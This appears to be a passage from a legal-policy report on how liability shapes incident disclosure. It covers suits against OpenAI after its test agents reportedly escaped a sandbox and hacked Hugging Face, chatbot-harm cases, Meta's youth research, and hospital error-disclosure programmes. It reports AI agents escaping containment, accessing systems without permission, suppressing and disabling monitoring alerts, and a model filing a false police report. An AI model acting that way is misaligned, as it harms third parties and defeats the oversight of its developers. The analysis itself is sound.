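Anthropic's review is arguably better evidence of willingness to disclose than OpenAI's announcement. Hugging Face was already reconstructing the attack by 20 July, so the chance that OpenAI's role would come out (q in the disclosure rule) was high, whereas Anthropic had to search its own records. But Anthropic did so after a competitor had admitted something worse, which probably reduced the damage to its reputation, and when journalists and officials were likely to ask whether it had similar problems.

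In July, KQED noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have publicly disclosed that a model had escaped containment. The silence of Google DeepMind, xAI and the others did not show that none of their models had escaped. Like the untested developers in the unraveling example, some may never have searched their logs.

### What Hugging Face asked for

In late July, Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, publicly demanded that OpenAI release the agents' traces, the records of what they had done, so that all researchers could study them. He also demanded $100 million of computing power for Hugging Face's users to build defences against cyberattacks. TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) reported that he did not sue.

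A lawsuit would have been a poor way to pursue these aims. Discovery might have given the traces to Hugging Face's lawyers but not to other researchers. Nothing published suggests that five datasets, some private code and the cost of the clean-up would have justified damages close to $100 million. Delangue was asking for a contribution to everyone's security, which a court would have had little basis to order.

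For the same reason, he had little leverage. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* (2026) reported on 27 July that OpenAI had agreed to neither demand. Full traces would show competitors how its models behave without safeguards, and a payment would set a price for an accident that is likely to happen again. The article also points out that the amount OpenAI owes depends on how one describes the event. Delangue called it the first cyberattack by autonomous agents, which suggests a new danger that the whole industry should pay to address. Some security researchers blamed a badly configured sandbox, which would make it an ordinary mistake by one company.

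OpenAI helped Hugging Face in other ways. It worked with the company on the investigation, contributed to its account of the incident, and admitted it to a programme that gives defenders access to OpenAI's models for security work. That access had some practical value because, when Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack, commercial AI tools refused to process the attacker's code, as they could not distinguish a victim from a hacker. Its staff had to use a Chinese open model to go through more than 17,000 actions. The excerpts OpenAI published in August met a small part of the demand for traces.

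### The LASST lawsuit

The first lawsuit came from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit that the agents had not hacked. LASST sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts stop business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. LASST argues that OpenAI acted unlawfully by violating the state's computer crime statute.

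That statute applies to anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer system or causes someone else to (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). LASST alleges that OpenAI employees or officers either knew what was happening or were wilfully blind to it, though nobody has suggested that an employee ordered an attack on Hugging Face. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST points to the company's decision to disable safeguards and then set agents tasks they could not solve as intended.

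California's bar on blaming an AI's autonomy, which LASST also cites, removes OpenAI's most obvious defence but does not prove that anyone at the company knew. LASST's most useful evidence of knowledge is the late May observations and the 27 June alert, both of which come from OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI can cite the same report in reply, according to which its leaders did not understand the early signs and, before testing resumed, its security team repaired the flaws it knew about.

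LASST must also show that it lost money or property, as the Unfair Competition Law requires of private plaintiffs. It says that it qualifies because it diverted staff and money to deal with the hack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). If the court disagrees, it could dismiss the case without deciding whether OpenAI broke the law.

LASST seeks an injunction, not damages. The injunction would bar OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, including through its agents, and from unfair practices that threaten the public with serious harm. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Lotz that he hoped this would push the whole industry to change how it develops AI. OpenAI called the break-in serious and said it had taken several actions in response, but described the lawsuit as "completely without merit".

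### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, in the same court and partly under the same law. As a state official, he does not have to show a loss of his own, so he avoids the problem LASST faces. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes two claims. The first is that OpenAI engaged in unfair competition by testing dangerous models in a poorly secured environment while assuring the public that it monitored them closely. The second is that its practices are a public nuisance, meaning they interfere with rights shared by a community or a large number of people.

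Bonta rejects the idea that the agents were beyond anyone's control and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", given what OpenAI knew about its models and its test environment. He says OpenAI claims that it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it, which would mean that its own monitoring had failed completely. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company's own alert came first, on 19 July, but the agents had by then been on the internet for 11 days.

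Bonta says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's report on the complaint. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. He says it responded to his subpoenas with some public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that described selected incidents in general terms.

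OpenAI may have a reasonable explanation for the gap between the two figures. Some of the 80 incidents may have affected only its own computers, and it may not have thought these worth announcing. It may also have legal grounds for withholding some documents. In the replies that reporters have quoted, OpenAI does not address the numbers. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who cited the technical report, the independent investigation and the company's notices to affected organisations as evidence of transparency. The spokesperson added that every major AI lab had identified the same problem, that the suit appeared to single OpenAI out, and that the company would keep working with Bonta's office.

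Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to end the practices and remove the nuisance. He also seeks restitution, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, OpenAI Group and the OpenAI Foundation. The total penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted each of 80 losses of control, the penalties would total $400,000 (80 × $2,500 × 2), a trivial sum for OpenAI. If it counted each of a million users misled by the company's safety claims, the penalties would total $5 billion.

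Neither lawsuit has led to a reported ruling. The state makes its allegations "based on information and belief", a standard phrase for claims a plaintiff thinks are true but has not yet proved. Discovery could resolve several of the factual disputes, including what the staff on call knew in June, unless the parties settle first.

A third lawsuit suggests that a company might have been sued even if it had stayed silent. On 12 November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together. But the incidents described at the start of Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) come mostly from the two companies that had disclosed the most. In one, an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government health database, and in another, an Anthropic model sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

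### Disclosure before and after legal pressure

OpenAI had published its most damaging admissions before either suit. Bonta announced his investigation in September, after the technical report, and served his subpoena on 30 September, the day after LASST sued. OpenAI continued to report problems after that, which suggests that lawsuits don't simply silence companies. In early October it said that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta cites both disclosures in his complaint.

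When OpenAI writes its own report, it chooses which incidents to include and how to word them, and it can describe its fixes alongside its failures. A subpoena for every incident takes away that choice. A company could therefore publish a great deal and still fight to keep its full records from a prosecutor without contradicting itself, as OpenAI did if Bonta's account is accurate.

The company has also widened the range of incidents it reports. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a page OpenAI has updated with incidents from July to September, says that the company first treated the break-in mainly as a security problem. OpenAI now regards the break-in as one result of misalignment, in which models pursue a task in ways their developer did not intend. By November, OpenAI's spokesperson was describing a new framework for identifying and disclosing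 more cases of misalignment. What the framework adds will depend on which incidents are included, and so far OpenAI has decided that itself.

The definition of an incident matters because the possible totals vary widely. OpenAI had disclosed 27 incidents and allegedly admitted to more than 80, while Lotz mentions reports of tens of thousands of possible examples of problematic agent behaviour. These figures probably count different things, from confirmed break-ins to unchecked automated alerts. A framework limited to harm to outsiders would have left out the message board in May, which was the most useful early warning.

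Some information became public only when others started looking. Constantin reports that LASST's complaint lists hacks that came to light after July, including a May attack on RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. OpenAI may not have known about all of these earlier, since it was still searching old records in the summer. Its disclosures therefore depended on how hard it searched as well as how willing it was to share what it found. Publicity, investigators and lawyers may all have affected the search.

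OpenAI was under legal pressure even before the lawsuits of September and November, so its conduct in July and August does not show how it behaved without such pressure. Florida had sued it in June over harm to consumers, and other states went on to sue over its chatbot. OpenAI's lawyers would certainly have expected claims from a break-in at another company. The September and November lawsuits made the threat more specific, which is a much smaller change than introducing liability where none existed.

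At the same time, a coalition of state attorneys general demanded transparency from OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* wrongly describes the experimental model as one the company had released. Press reports described inquiries by the US Federal Trade Commission and the European Commission, and Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. A company might publish a detailed report to satisfy such officials, or to persuade legislators that it needs no stricter law, even if nobody could sue it for damages.

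Anthropic made a securities filing in October as it prepared to sell shares to the public. A company at that stage has to describe important risks to investors, and it can owe them damages if it leaves one out. Investors may also prefer to hear bad news before they buy. If Anthropic disclosed its breaches partly to avoid such liability, then liability to shareholders encouraged the disclosure. The owners of the systems its models had entered would have gained the information without doing anything to obtain it.

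## Lawsuits over chatbots and social media that rely on companies' own research

LASST and California drew on what OpenAI had published about the break-in. People who sue over injuries they blame on a chatbot or social network also use companies' published reports, along with internal studies, emails and testimony. Proof that a company knew of a danger can support negligence claims and punitive damages. It can also show what a missing warning should have included, or why a reassuring advertisement was misleading.

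### Florida's case against OpenAI

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026 over harm he attributes to ChatGPT. The ABA Journal reports that the ten counts include negligence, strict liability, public nuisance and fraudulent misrepresentation. Uthmeier also relies on the state's consumer protection statute, under which a company owes up to $10,000 per violation if it knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. Because "should have known" is enough, OpenAI would gain less from not testing than it would under a rule that required actual knowledge.

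*Complaint* (2026), from the Florida Attorney General's office, uses a sentence from OpenAI's own 2023 technical report on GPT-4 as one of its main pieces of evidence. There, the company acknowledged that the model might respond to unsafe input with undesirable content, "such as giving advice on committing crimes". Attorney General Uthmeier concludes that OpenAI has known for years that ChatGPT advises people on how best to commit dangerous acts.

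The sentence shows only that OpenAI foresaw a type of failure, not how often it would happen or whether it would lead to violence. In the same report, OpenAI described training meant to reduce such answers and said that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82 percent less often than its predecessor, which a jury could treat as evidence of care.

Uthmeier also quotes an OpenAI post from April 2025 about sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree with its user. In it, OpenAI admitted that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". Uthmeier connects this to five users of the model, including Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself. But the post was about an update that OpenAI released and withdrew in late April, about two weeks after Raine died, so it cannot describe the version he used. The post may still help show that OpenAI's testing could miss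 this kind of fault.

The evidence about what happened inside OpenAI is more mixed.

| Evidence | Type | What it might help prove | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 report and sycophancy post | Company documents | OpenAI foresaw harmful or flattering answers | General, and written partly to describe fixes |
| Post by Jan Leike, a departing safety leader, that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | Public statement by an insider | Managers neglected safety | An opinion that identifies no particular defect |
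| Deposition of former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and court testimony of former director Tasha McCauley | Testimony | Altman misled colleagues and the board | Concerns the company's management, not a user's injury |
| Account of a one-week safety evaluation of GPT-4o | Allegation, drawn largely from press reports | OpenAI released the model without adequate testing | Needs witnesses or internal records |

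The last item could matter most. Uthmeier alleges that OpenAI moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google by a day, that it cut months of testing to a week, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. He also alleges that the team that assesses catastrophic risks later called the process "squeezed". The state claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements and makes all its other allegations on information and belief. In discovery, it can ask for test schedules and emails, which could settle whether these allegations are true.

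Some of the material comes from litigation unrelated to injured users. Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit structure brought to light the private diary of Greg Brockman, the company's president. Uthmeier quotes Brockman asking himself what would take him to $1 billion, as evidence that profit came before safety. Companies deciding what to write down therefore have to consider lawsuits they cannot yet foresee.

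In a press release, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, Florida accuses the company of suppressing internal safety warnings. The state devotes more of its complaint to managers who ignored or overruled warnings than to suppression. The difference matters for information sharing because a company can circulate a warning freely among its staff and still disregard it.

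OpenAI responded that it was adding safeguards for minors, including a tool that predicts a user's age and others that help parents monitor use. It also said it trains its models to be safe, according to eWeek's *Florida Sues OpenAI Over Child Safety Concerns*. OpenAI moved the case to federal court, where Judge Aileen Cannon was to oversee it, WQCS reported in *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). In September a federal judge sent the case back to state court for lack of jurisdiction, Mealey's reported in *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). The ruling did not address whether the allegations were true.

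Later that month, Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that he relied on several incidents OpenAI had itself described, including the Hugging Face break-in. He also used Altman's public support for slowing down AI. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) quotes the state's argument that the defendants "have publicly endorsed" the injunction. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company".

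### Claims by families and victims

Many of the injuries in Florida's complaint were first alleged in private lawsuits. Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT helped their son plan his suicide and discouraged him from letting his family find out. OpenAI denied causing his death. It said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken the company's terms of use.

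Other families allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice. Sam Nelson's parents say it told their son he could safely combine kratom, a herbal supplement, with the anxiety drug Xanax. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes parents' claim that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for their daughter to taper off the medicine that controlled her seizures. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more lawsuits in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

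Three further suits concern the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which a student killed two people after consulting ChatGPT. OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss them, arguing that it is not liable for a criminal's use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). It also invoked free speech, and a victim's widow responded that the First Amendment does not protect its conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). If OpenAI won on these grounds, the plaintiffs might never see its internal records, regardless of what its staff knew.

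A court had already considered similar defences in a case against Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters. Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its characters, killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, and was not prepared at that stage to hold that its output was protected speech.

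Garcia also sued Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and rehired its founders. She alleged that Google had earlier considered similar technology too dangerous to release, which would make its internal safety work evidence against it. In January 2026, before any jury had decided what Google knew, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with her and families in several other states on undisclosed terms.

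### Meta's research on young users

The litigation against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is a better test of whether lawsuits lead companies to do less research on harm. Meta had a large research staff, some of its findings leaked, and it then faced thousands of claims.

In 2021 the Wall Street Journal published internal Meta research leaked by Frances Haugen, a former employee. According to a 2019 slide, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Meta replied that the figure covered only girls who already reported such issues, and that on 11 of 12 measures of well-being, more of the girls who were struggling said Instagram helped than said it hurt. Both sides were describing the same surveys, which recorded what teenagers believed about Instagram and could not establish its effect on them.

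States, school districts and families sued in the following years. In September 2025 the Washington Post reported on documents that current and former employees had given to Congress. The employees alleged that after the leak, Meta's lawyers screened, edited and sometimes blocked research on young people's safety in virtual reality. Lawyers had also suggested being involved in sensitive studies so that attorney-client privilege, which keeps legal advice out of discovery, might cover the results. Two former researchers gave similar testimony to a Senate subcommittee. Meta called this a false narrative built from a few examples, and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, since the start of 2022.

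The next month, a judge in the District of Columbia examined some of the lawyers' advice and found that they had told researchers to remove or limit findings to reduce Meta's liability. She ruled that privilege did not protect those communications, because it does not cover advice that furthers a crime or fraud. Meta said the discussions were routine and that nobody had deleted any findings.

This is fairly strong evidence that the threat of liability changed what Meta's researchers wrote, but weaker evidence that Meta did less research. There is no earlier total to compare with the 180 studies, and a count cannot show whether researchers avoided the most awkward questions. The leak also brought bad publicity and hearings in Congress, either of which could have made Meta more cautious even without lawsuits.

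Meta had stopped at least one study before most of the lawsuits began. Court papers unsealed in November 2025 describe Project Mercury, in which Meta and the survey company Nielsen asked people to stop using Facebook. Those who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The plaintiffs allege that Meta suppressed this evidence of harm, and they quote an employee who compared it to tobacco companies keeping quiet about cigarettes. Meta says it ended the project because the method was flawed. That objection is reasonable, since participants knew they had stopped using Facebook and may have expected to feel better, but a company that wanted an answer could have improved the design and tried again.

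In March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for violating the state's consumer protection law, and a Los Angeles jury awarded a young woman $6 million against Meta and YouTube. Jurors in both trials saw internal documents, and Meta disputed both verdicts. Another company might decide to fix problems its researchers find or to employ fewer researchers.

The public learned about Project Mercury and the lawyers' advice through litigation, so discovery can expose even an effort to avoid leaving evidence. But if fear of discovery stops a company from starting a study, there are no findings to uncover. The benefit of discovery is therefore much easier to observe than its harm, and counting embarrassing documents will tend to overstate its value.

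American evidence law already tries to reduce a similar problem. A plaintiff generally cannot use a safety measure that a company took after an accident to prove that it had been careless before, because allowing this would discourage companies from taking such measures. Many courts do not extend this protection to the investigation that led to the measure. In the hospital example, the patient therefore could not prove negligence by showing that the developer later made its assistant ask before deleting anything, but she might be able to use the memo that explained why the change was necessary.

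### Comparing safety reports with public claims

If a company's safety report contradicts its advertising, a plaintiff can make a case without leaked documents. Uthmeier alleges that OpenAI falsely represented that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. To prove this, he would identify the statement, compare it with what the company had found or done, and show that it was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. A company that promised months of testing but did only a week would have little defence. Vague statements are harder to challenge. OpenAI's assurance that safety is "core to our mission", for example, is arguably too general to be false.

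Safety reports, which California now requires of large frontier developers, make these comparisons easier. Suppose the hospital's vendor advertises that its assistant never deletes records without approval, but the developer's report gives a rate of two unapproved deletions per thousand sessions. If the vendor had read the report, the hospital would have good evidence of deception. The vendor could reply that the report was public, but buyers are more likely to see the advertisement.

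The same reply works better against shareholders. In an ordinary securities fraud case, investors must show that the company knowingly or recklessly misled them about something important and that they lost money as a result. If the safety report was already public, the company can argue that the share price reflected the risk. Silence about a danger is not usually fraud alone, but describing a model's safety record while leaving out its worst failure can be. Investors who buy shares under a misleading registration statement, which a company files before selling shares to the public, generally do not have to prove that the company meant to mislead them.

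Publishing a detailed report can therefore protect a company from shareholder lawsuits but help its customers sue it. The company can reduce both risks by making more modest claims in its advertising, which would benefit the public. Unless the law specifies what a report must contain, the company can also write one so vague that it contradicts nothing.

### Executives' warnings in the November 2026 lawsuit

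Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and two other nonprofits are suing five AI companies, which they accuse of admitting that their technology is dangerous and building it anyway. Uthmeier, by contrast, accuses OpenAI of calling a dangerous product safe. LASST's founder is one of the nonprofits' lawyers.

They quote Altman's 2015 prediction that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 percent chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". They also cite a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity", and remarks by Musk and by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Their most recent example is Anthropic's amended registration statement of 10 November, which warned investors that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what the entire insurance industry could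 underwrite. The warning helps protect Anthropic from its shareholders, but within two days it was being used as evidence against the company.

Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that nonprofits suing AI companies want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. The nonprofits argue that the companies violate California's Unfair Competition Law by endangering public health and interfering with property such as computer systems. They also say they had to divert resources from their other work. The companies did not immediately comment.

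The quotations make it hard for the companies to argue that nobody could have foreseen a catastrophe. They are much less useful for showing that a particular model is dangerous now, because Altman made his prediction before OpenAI existed and Amodei's 25 percent estimate is a personal judgement about the future of AI as a whole. The recent incidents, in which agents entered systems without permission, are closer to what a court usually needs for an injunction.

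If the nonprofits won mainly because of the warnings, executives would have reason to stop giving them. That silence would hurt legislators and investors more than silence about a minor fault, since few outsiders can judge what unreleased models can do. Executives would still have other reasons to speak, including influencing regulation and complying with securities law.

### How evidence stays out of public view

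A company can lose a dispute over discovery and still keep its documents from the public. Early in a large case, the two sides usually ask the judge for a protective order, which restricts what each may do with the other's documents. Under a broad order, a company marks files as confidential when it hands them over, and the judge reviews a file only if somebody challenges the label. Plaintiffs' lawyers often agree to broad orders because they get the documents sooner.

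Courts apply a stricter test for keeping a document secret once a party files it in support of an important motion or shows it to a jury. The account of Project Mercury became public in this way, years after the study ended. A case that settles early may never reach that stage. The plaintiff's lawyers may then have to return or destroy the documents they received, and another family with the same complaint has to start from the beginning.

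A confidential settlement may also forbid the plaintiff to discuss the facts. This spares the company some of the consequences of being caught, because other victims and customers learn little from the case. The plaintiff may get more money in exchange, and a bereaved family may want privacy as much as the company does. People who would benefit from publication, such as other users of the same chatbot, have no part in the negotiation.

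Florida limits this kind of secrecy. Its Sunshine in Litigation Act bars courts from issuing orders that conceal a public hazard, and makes agreements to conceal one unenforceable. The Act's definition of a hazard covers devices, products, procedures and other things that have caused injury and are likely to do so again, so it might include ChatGPT even if OpenAI persuaded a court that a chatbot is not a product. The Act protects trade secrets only if they are not relevant to the hazard. Federal courts apply their own rules on protective orders, so the return of Uthmeier's case to state court could affect how much of the evidence stays secret.

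## How hospitals admit errors, protect reports and pay patients

When a doctor made a mistake that the patient did not know about, American hospitals had to decide whether to disclose it, and their lawyers used to advise saying nothing. In the past 25 years, some hospitals have started admitting errors and offering patients money, and researchers have counted the claims that followed.

### Why hospitals expected more claims

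*Hospital disclosure practices* (Lamb, Studdert and Bohmer, 2003) reports a survey of hospital risk managers from early 2002. More than half said their hospital would always disclose a death or serious injury. When the survey described specific cases, however, they were less willing to disclose preventable harm than equally severe harm that was not preventable. Hospitals with major worries about malpractice suits were twice as likely as others to be reluctant to disclose preventable harm. This fits the theory that liability discourages disclosure, although hospitals that worry about lawsuits may also differ from others in other ways.

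Reformers replied that patients sue because they feel ignored or deceived, so honesty should reduce lawsuits. Studdert, Mello and colleagues modelled the effect of disclosure in *Disclosure of medical injury to patients* (2007). They thought litigation would grow instead, and that the important question was by how much.

The main reason to doubt that disclosure reduces claims is that very few injured patients sue. Among patients whom New York hospitals negligently injured in 1984, fewer than 3 percent filed a claim, and many of the rest probably never learned that anyone had made a mistake. Suppose a hospital negligently injures 1,000 patients and 30 of them sue. If disclosure persuades half of the 30 not to sue but prompts 5 percent of the other 970 to sue, claims rise from 30 to about 64. In this example, claims fall only if disclosure prompts fewer than about 1.5 percent of the 970 to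 sue.

### The Michigan programme

In July 2001 the University of Michigan Health System began admitting fault and offering compensation whenever its own investigation found an error. If the investigators found none, they explained why, and the health system defended any lawsuit vigorously. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) covers 1,131 claims made between 1995 and 2007.

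| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per month, per 100,000 patient encounters | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per month, per 100,000 patient encounters | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |
| Average cost of a lawsuit | $405,921 | $228,308 |
| Claims paid per year | 53.2 | 31.7 |

Total liability costs fell by about 59 percent relative to the hospital's revenue. Nearly all of the improvement was in lawsuits, and the rate of claims that patients settled or dropped without suing did not change significantly.

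The study had no comparison hospitals, so statewide changes may explain some of its results. Michigan had capped some damages in 1994, and malpractice claims were falling across the state in the later years of the study. However, from 2003 to 2008 the hospital spent about 39 percent less than its actuaries had predicted from its earlier record. The hospital also had unusual advantages. It insured itself, employed almost all of its doctors, and usually settled in its own name, so an individual doctor's name rarely went into the national database of malpractice payments. A hospital whose doctors buy their own insurance would find it harder to keep their names out of the database.

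The fall in paid claims is harder to interpret, because the number of payments should have risen sharply if Michigan had been finding and paying the many patients who would never have sued. Kachalia and colleagues acknowledge the concern that staff may not have disclosed every error, though they also suggest that patients suffered fewer injuries or were satisfied with an honest explanation. The programme shows that a hospital can admit errors and offer compensation without paying more overall. It does not refute the 2007 forecast, because nobody knows how many injured patients staff told about the errors.

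### The controlled studies in Massachusetts

Several Massachusetts hospitals later adopted similar programmes. In *Outcomes In Two Massachusetts Hospital Systems Give Reason For Optimism*, Mello, Kachalia and colleagues followed cases at four of them from 2013 to 2015. The hospitals found that 91 percent of events did not qualify for compensation, and only 5 percent led to claims or lawsuits. The median payment was $75,000. Stanford Health Policy's *In patient injury cases, revealing facts & offering apology does not lead to increase in lawsuits* compares this with a national median of about $225,000 for patients who won malpractice suits in 2015. Patients who sue and win may well have worse injuries, so the difference is a poor measure of how much early payment saves.

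*Effects Of A Communication-And-Resolution Program On Hospitals' Malpractice Claims And Costs* (Kachalia, Sands and colleagues, 2018) added a comparison with similar hospitals that had no programme. Trends in new claims and defence costs improved at some of the four hospitals. Other outcomes did not change significantly, and no hospital's trends got worse.

LeCraw, Montanera and Mroz (2023), in *Reassessing the Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program*, objected that the comparison hospitals were unsuitable. At one of the academic medical centres with a programme, three of six trends differed significantly from those at the comparison hospitals before the programme began. They also objected that the 2018 team had found a significant change at the centre but not at the comparison hospitals, which does not prove that the two changes differ. For new claims, the trend's slope changed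 by −0.043 at the centre and by +0.002 at the comparison hospitals. The difference of −0.045 is less than 1.5 times its standard error of 0.031, and researchers usually look for a ratio of about 2.

LeCraw and colleagues calculated that compensation costs at the centre also tripled, relative to the comparison hospitals, as soon as the programme started. This might mean that disclosure was expensive, or that the hospital had begun paying people it would once have ignored, which was the purpose of the programme.

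Yitshak-Sade, Kachalia and colleagues (2023) argued in *Reply to LeCraw, Montanera, and Mroz on Hospitals' Malpractice Claims and Costs* that this method did not suit their questions and gave inaccurate results. In *A Rejoinder on the Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program*, LeCraw, Montanera and Mroz (2023) welcomed the other team's statement that it had not intended a causal analysis. The Massachusetts data are therefore weak evidence that the programmes reduced claims, and they cannot rule out a temporary rise in costs.

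LeCraw's study of one of these programmes, at the Tennessee hospital system Erlanger, found that claims fell by 66 percent and defence costs by 51 percent (Insurance Journal, 2018). *Medical apology laws don't reduce malpractice lawsuits* (Lesaca, 2026) describes a 2025 study of a Tennessee hospital that found a smaller but still large reduction in claims, of 42 percent compared with the rest of the state. It also cites a 2026 review in which claims and costs either fell or stayed the same, with little evidence about the effect on safety. Hospitals that volunteer for such a programme and then publish their results may be better run than most, so other hospitals would probably see smaller reductions.

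### Apology laws

Fields, Mello and Kachalia (2020), in *Apology laws and malpractice liability*, counted 39 American states with laws that keep certain statements to patients out of evidence. Most of these laws protect only expressions of sympathy, such as "I'm sorry this happened". A minority also protect an explanation or an admission of fault. Lawmakers hoped that doctors would apologise more and patients would sue less.

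McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019), in *"Sorry" Is Never Enough*, tested the effect of laws that keep a doctor's apology out of court. They used data from a large national insurer, covering about 90 percent of the doctors in one specialty from 2004 to 2011. The laws made no substantial difference for doctors who regularly performed surgery. For the others, they raised the probability of a lawsuit to almost one and a half times the national average, and the average payment also rose. A likely explanation is that surgical patients already know that something can go wrong, while other patients may first learn of an error from the apology and can then hire a lawyer, even though they cannot quote the apology in court.

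The data did not record which doctors apologised, so the study measures the effect of the laws, not of apologies. Ho and Liu reached a more favourable result with a national database of malpractice payments. According to the review *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics*, they found that payments were 13 percent ($32,342) lower in states with an apology law. Their database leaves out every claim that ended without payment, so it cannot show whether more patients sued, and the insurer's data are better on that question. Differences in specialties and years might explain some of the remaining conflict over payments.

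Apology laws change what a jury hears, but an injured patient may still need compensation. If the hospital in the earlier example apologises to the patient who reacted to the antibiotic, she still has medical bills and lost wages, and she now knows who made the mistake. A lawsuit would give her a 60 percent chance of winning $250,000. Her lawyer would take a third of any award, so she can expect $100,000 on average. The hospital can expect to pay $150,000 in damages and perhaps $60,000 to defend itself. Any early payment between $100,000 and $210,000 would leave both of them better off, on average, than a trial.

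If the patient has only a 3 percent chance of suing, however, silence costs the hospital $6,300 on average, much less than any fair offer. A hospital that cared only about money would make offers to the patients most likely to sue and say nothing to the rest. Payment programmes therefore depend on a duty to disclose, professional ethics, or savings from preventing the next injury.

### Confidential reports under the 2005 Act

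The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 created a voluntary, confidential channel to help hospitals learn from each other's errors, which telling the patient does not do. A hospital can send reports to a patient safety organisation, a federally listed body that compares its members' reports and advises them. The Act protects what a hospital prepares for the organisation and the organisation's own analysis. With narrow exceptions, nobody can obtain this material in discovery or use it in civil, criminal or disciplinary proceedings, and people who leak it risk a fine.

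This protection is much stronger than that of an apology law. But the Act does not protect medical records, bills or other original documents, even if the hospital sends copies to the organisation. As long as somebody kept the original record, the patient can find out which drug she received and when, though she may not find out why the hospital thinks the error happened.

Most of the court disputes concern documents with more than one purpose, because a hospital may use the same incident report to learn from a mistake and to satisfy a state regulator. Courts have drawn the line in different places:

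- In 2012 an Illinois appeals court let the pharmacy chain Walgreens withhold incident reports from a state regulator.
- In 2014 the Kentucky Supreme Court refused to protect an incident report that state rules required a hospital to create. Two years later it gave hospitals more room, provided they met their state duties in another way.
- In 2017 the Florida Supreme Court held that the Act did not override patients' right under the state constitution to see records of adverse incidents.
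- In 2024 a federal appeals court rejected a test that protected documents only if a hospital had created them solely for a patient safety organisation.

The federal health department's 2016 guidance takes a middle position. Records that a hospital needs to meet an outside obligation stay unprotected, even if the hospital sends them to a patient safety organisation. This seems the right principle for a reporting law, but hospitals and courts can still disagree about what an outside obligation requires.

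Protection for internal reviews can also conflict with honesty towards patients. *Open discussion of an adverse patient incident*, an article from the law firm Baker Donelson, describes a 2025 Tennessee case about a separate state privilege. A man had died after an emergency department assessed and discharged him, and hospital representatives then met his widow. The court had to decide whether the privilege covered what they told her. The state's hospital association, THA (2026), reports that legislators have since passed a law to preserve open communication with patients while protecting hospitals' quality reviews. Without a clear rule, a hospital may worry that explaining an error will end the confidentiality of its investigation, and a family may be unable to use the explanation in court.

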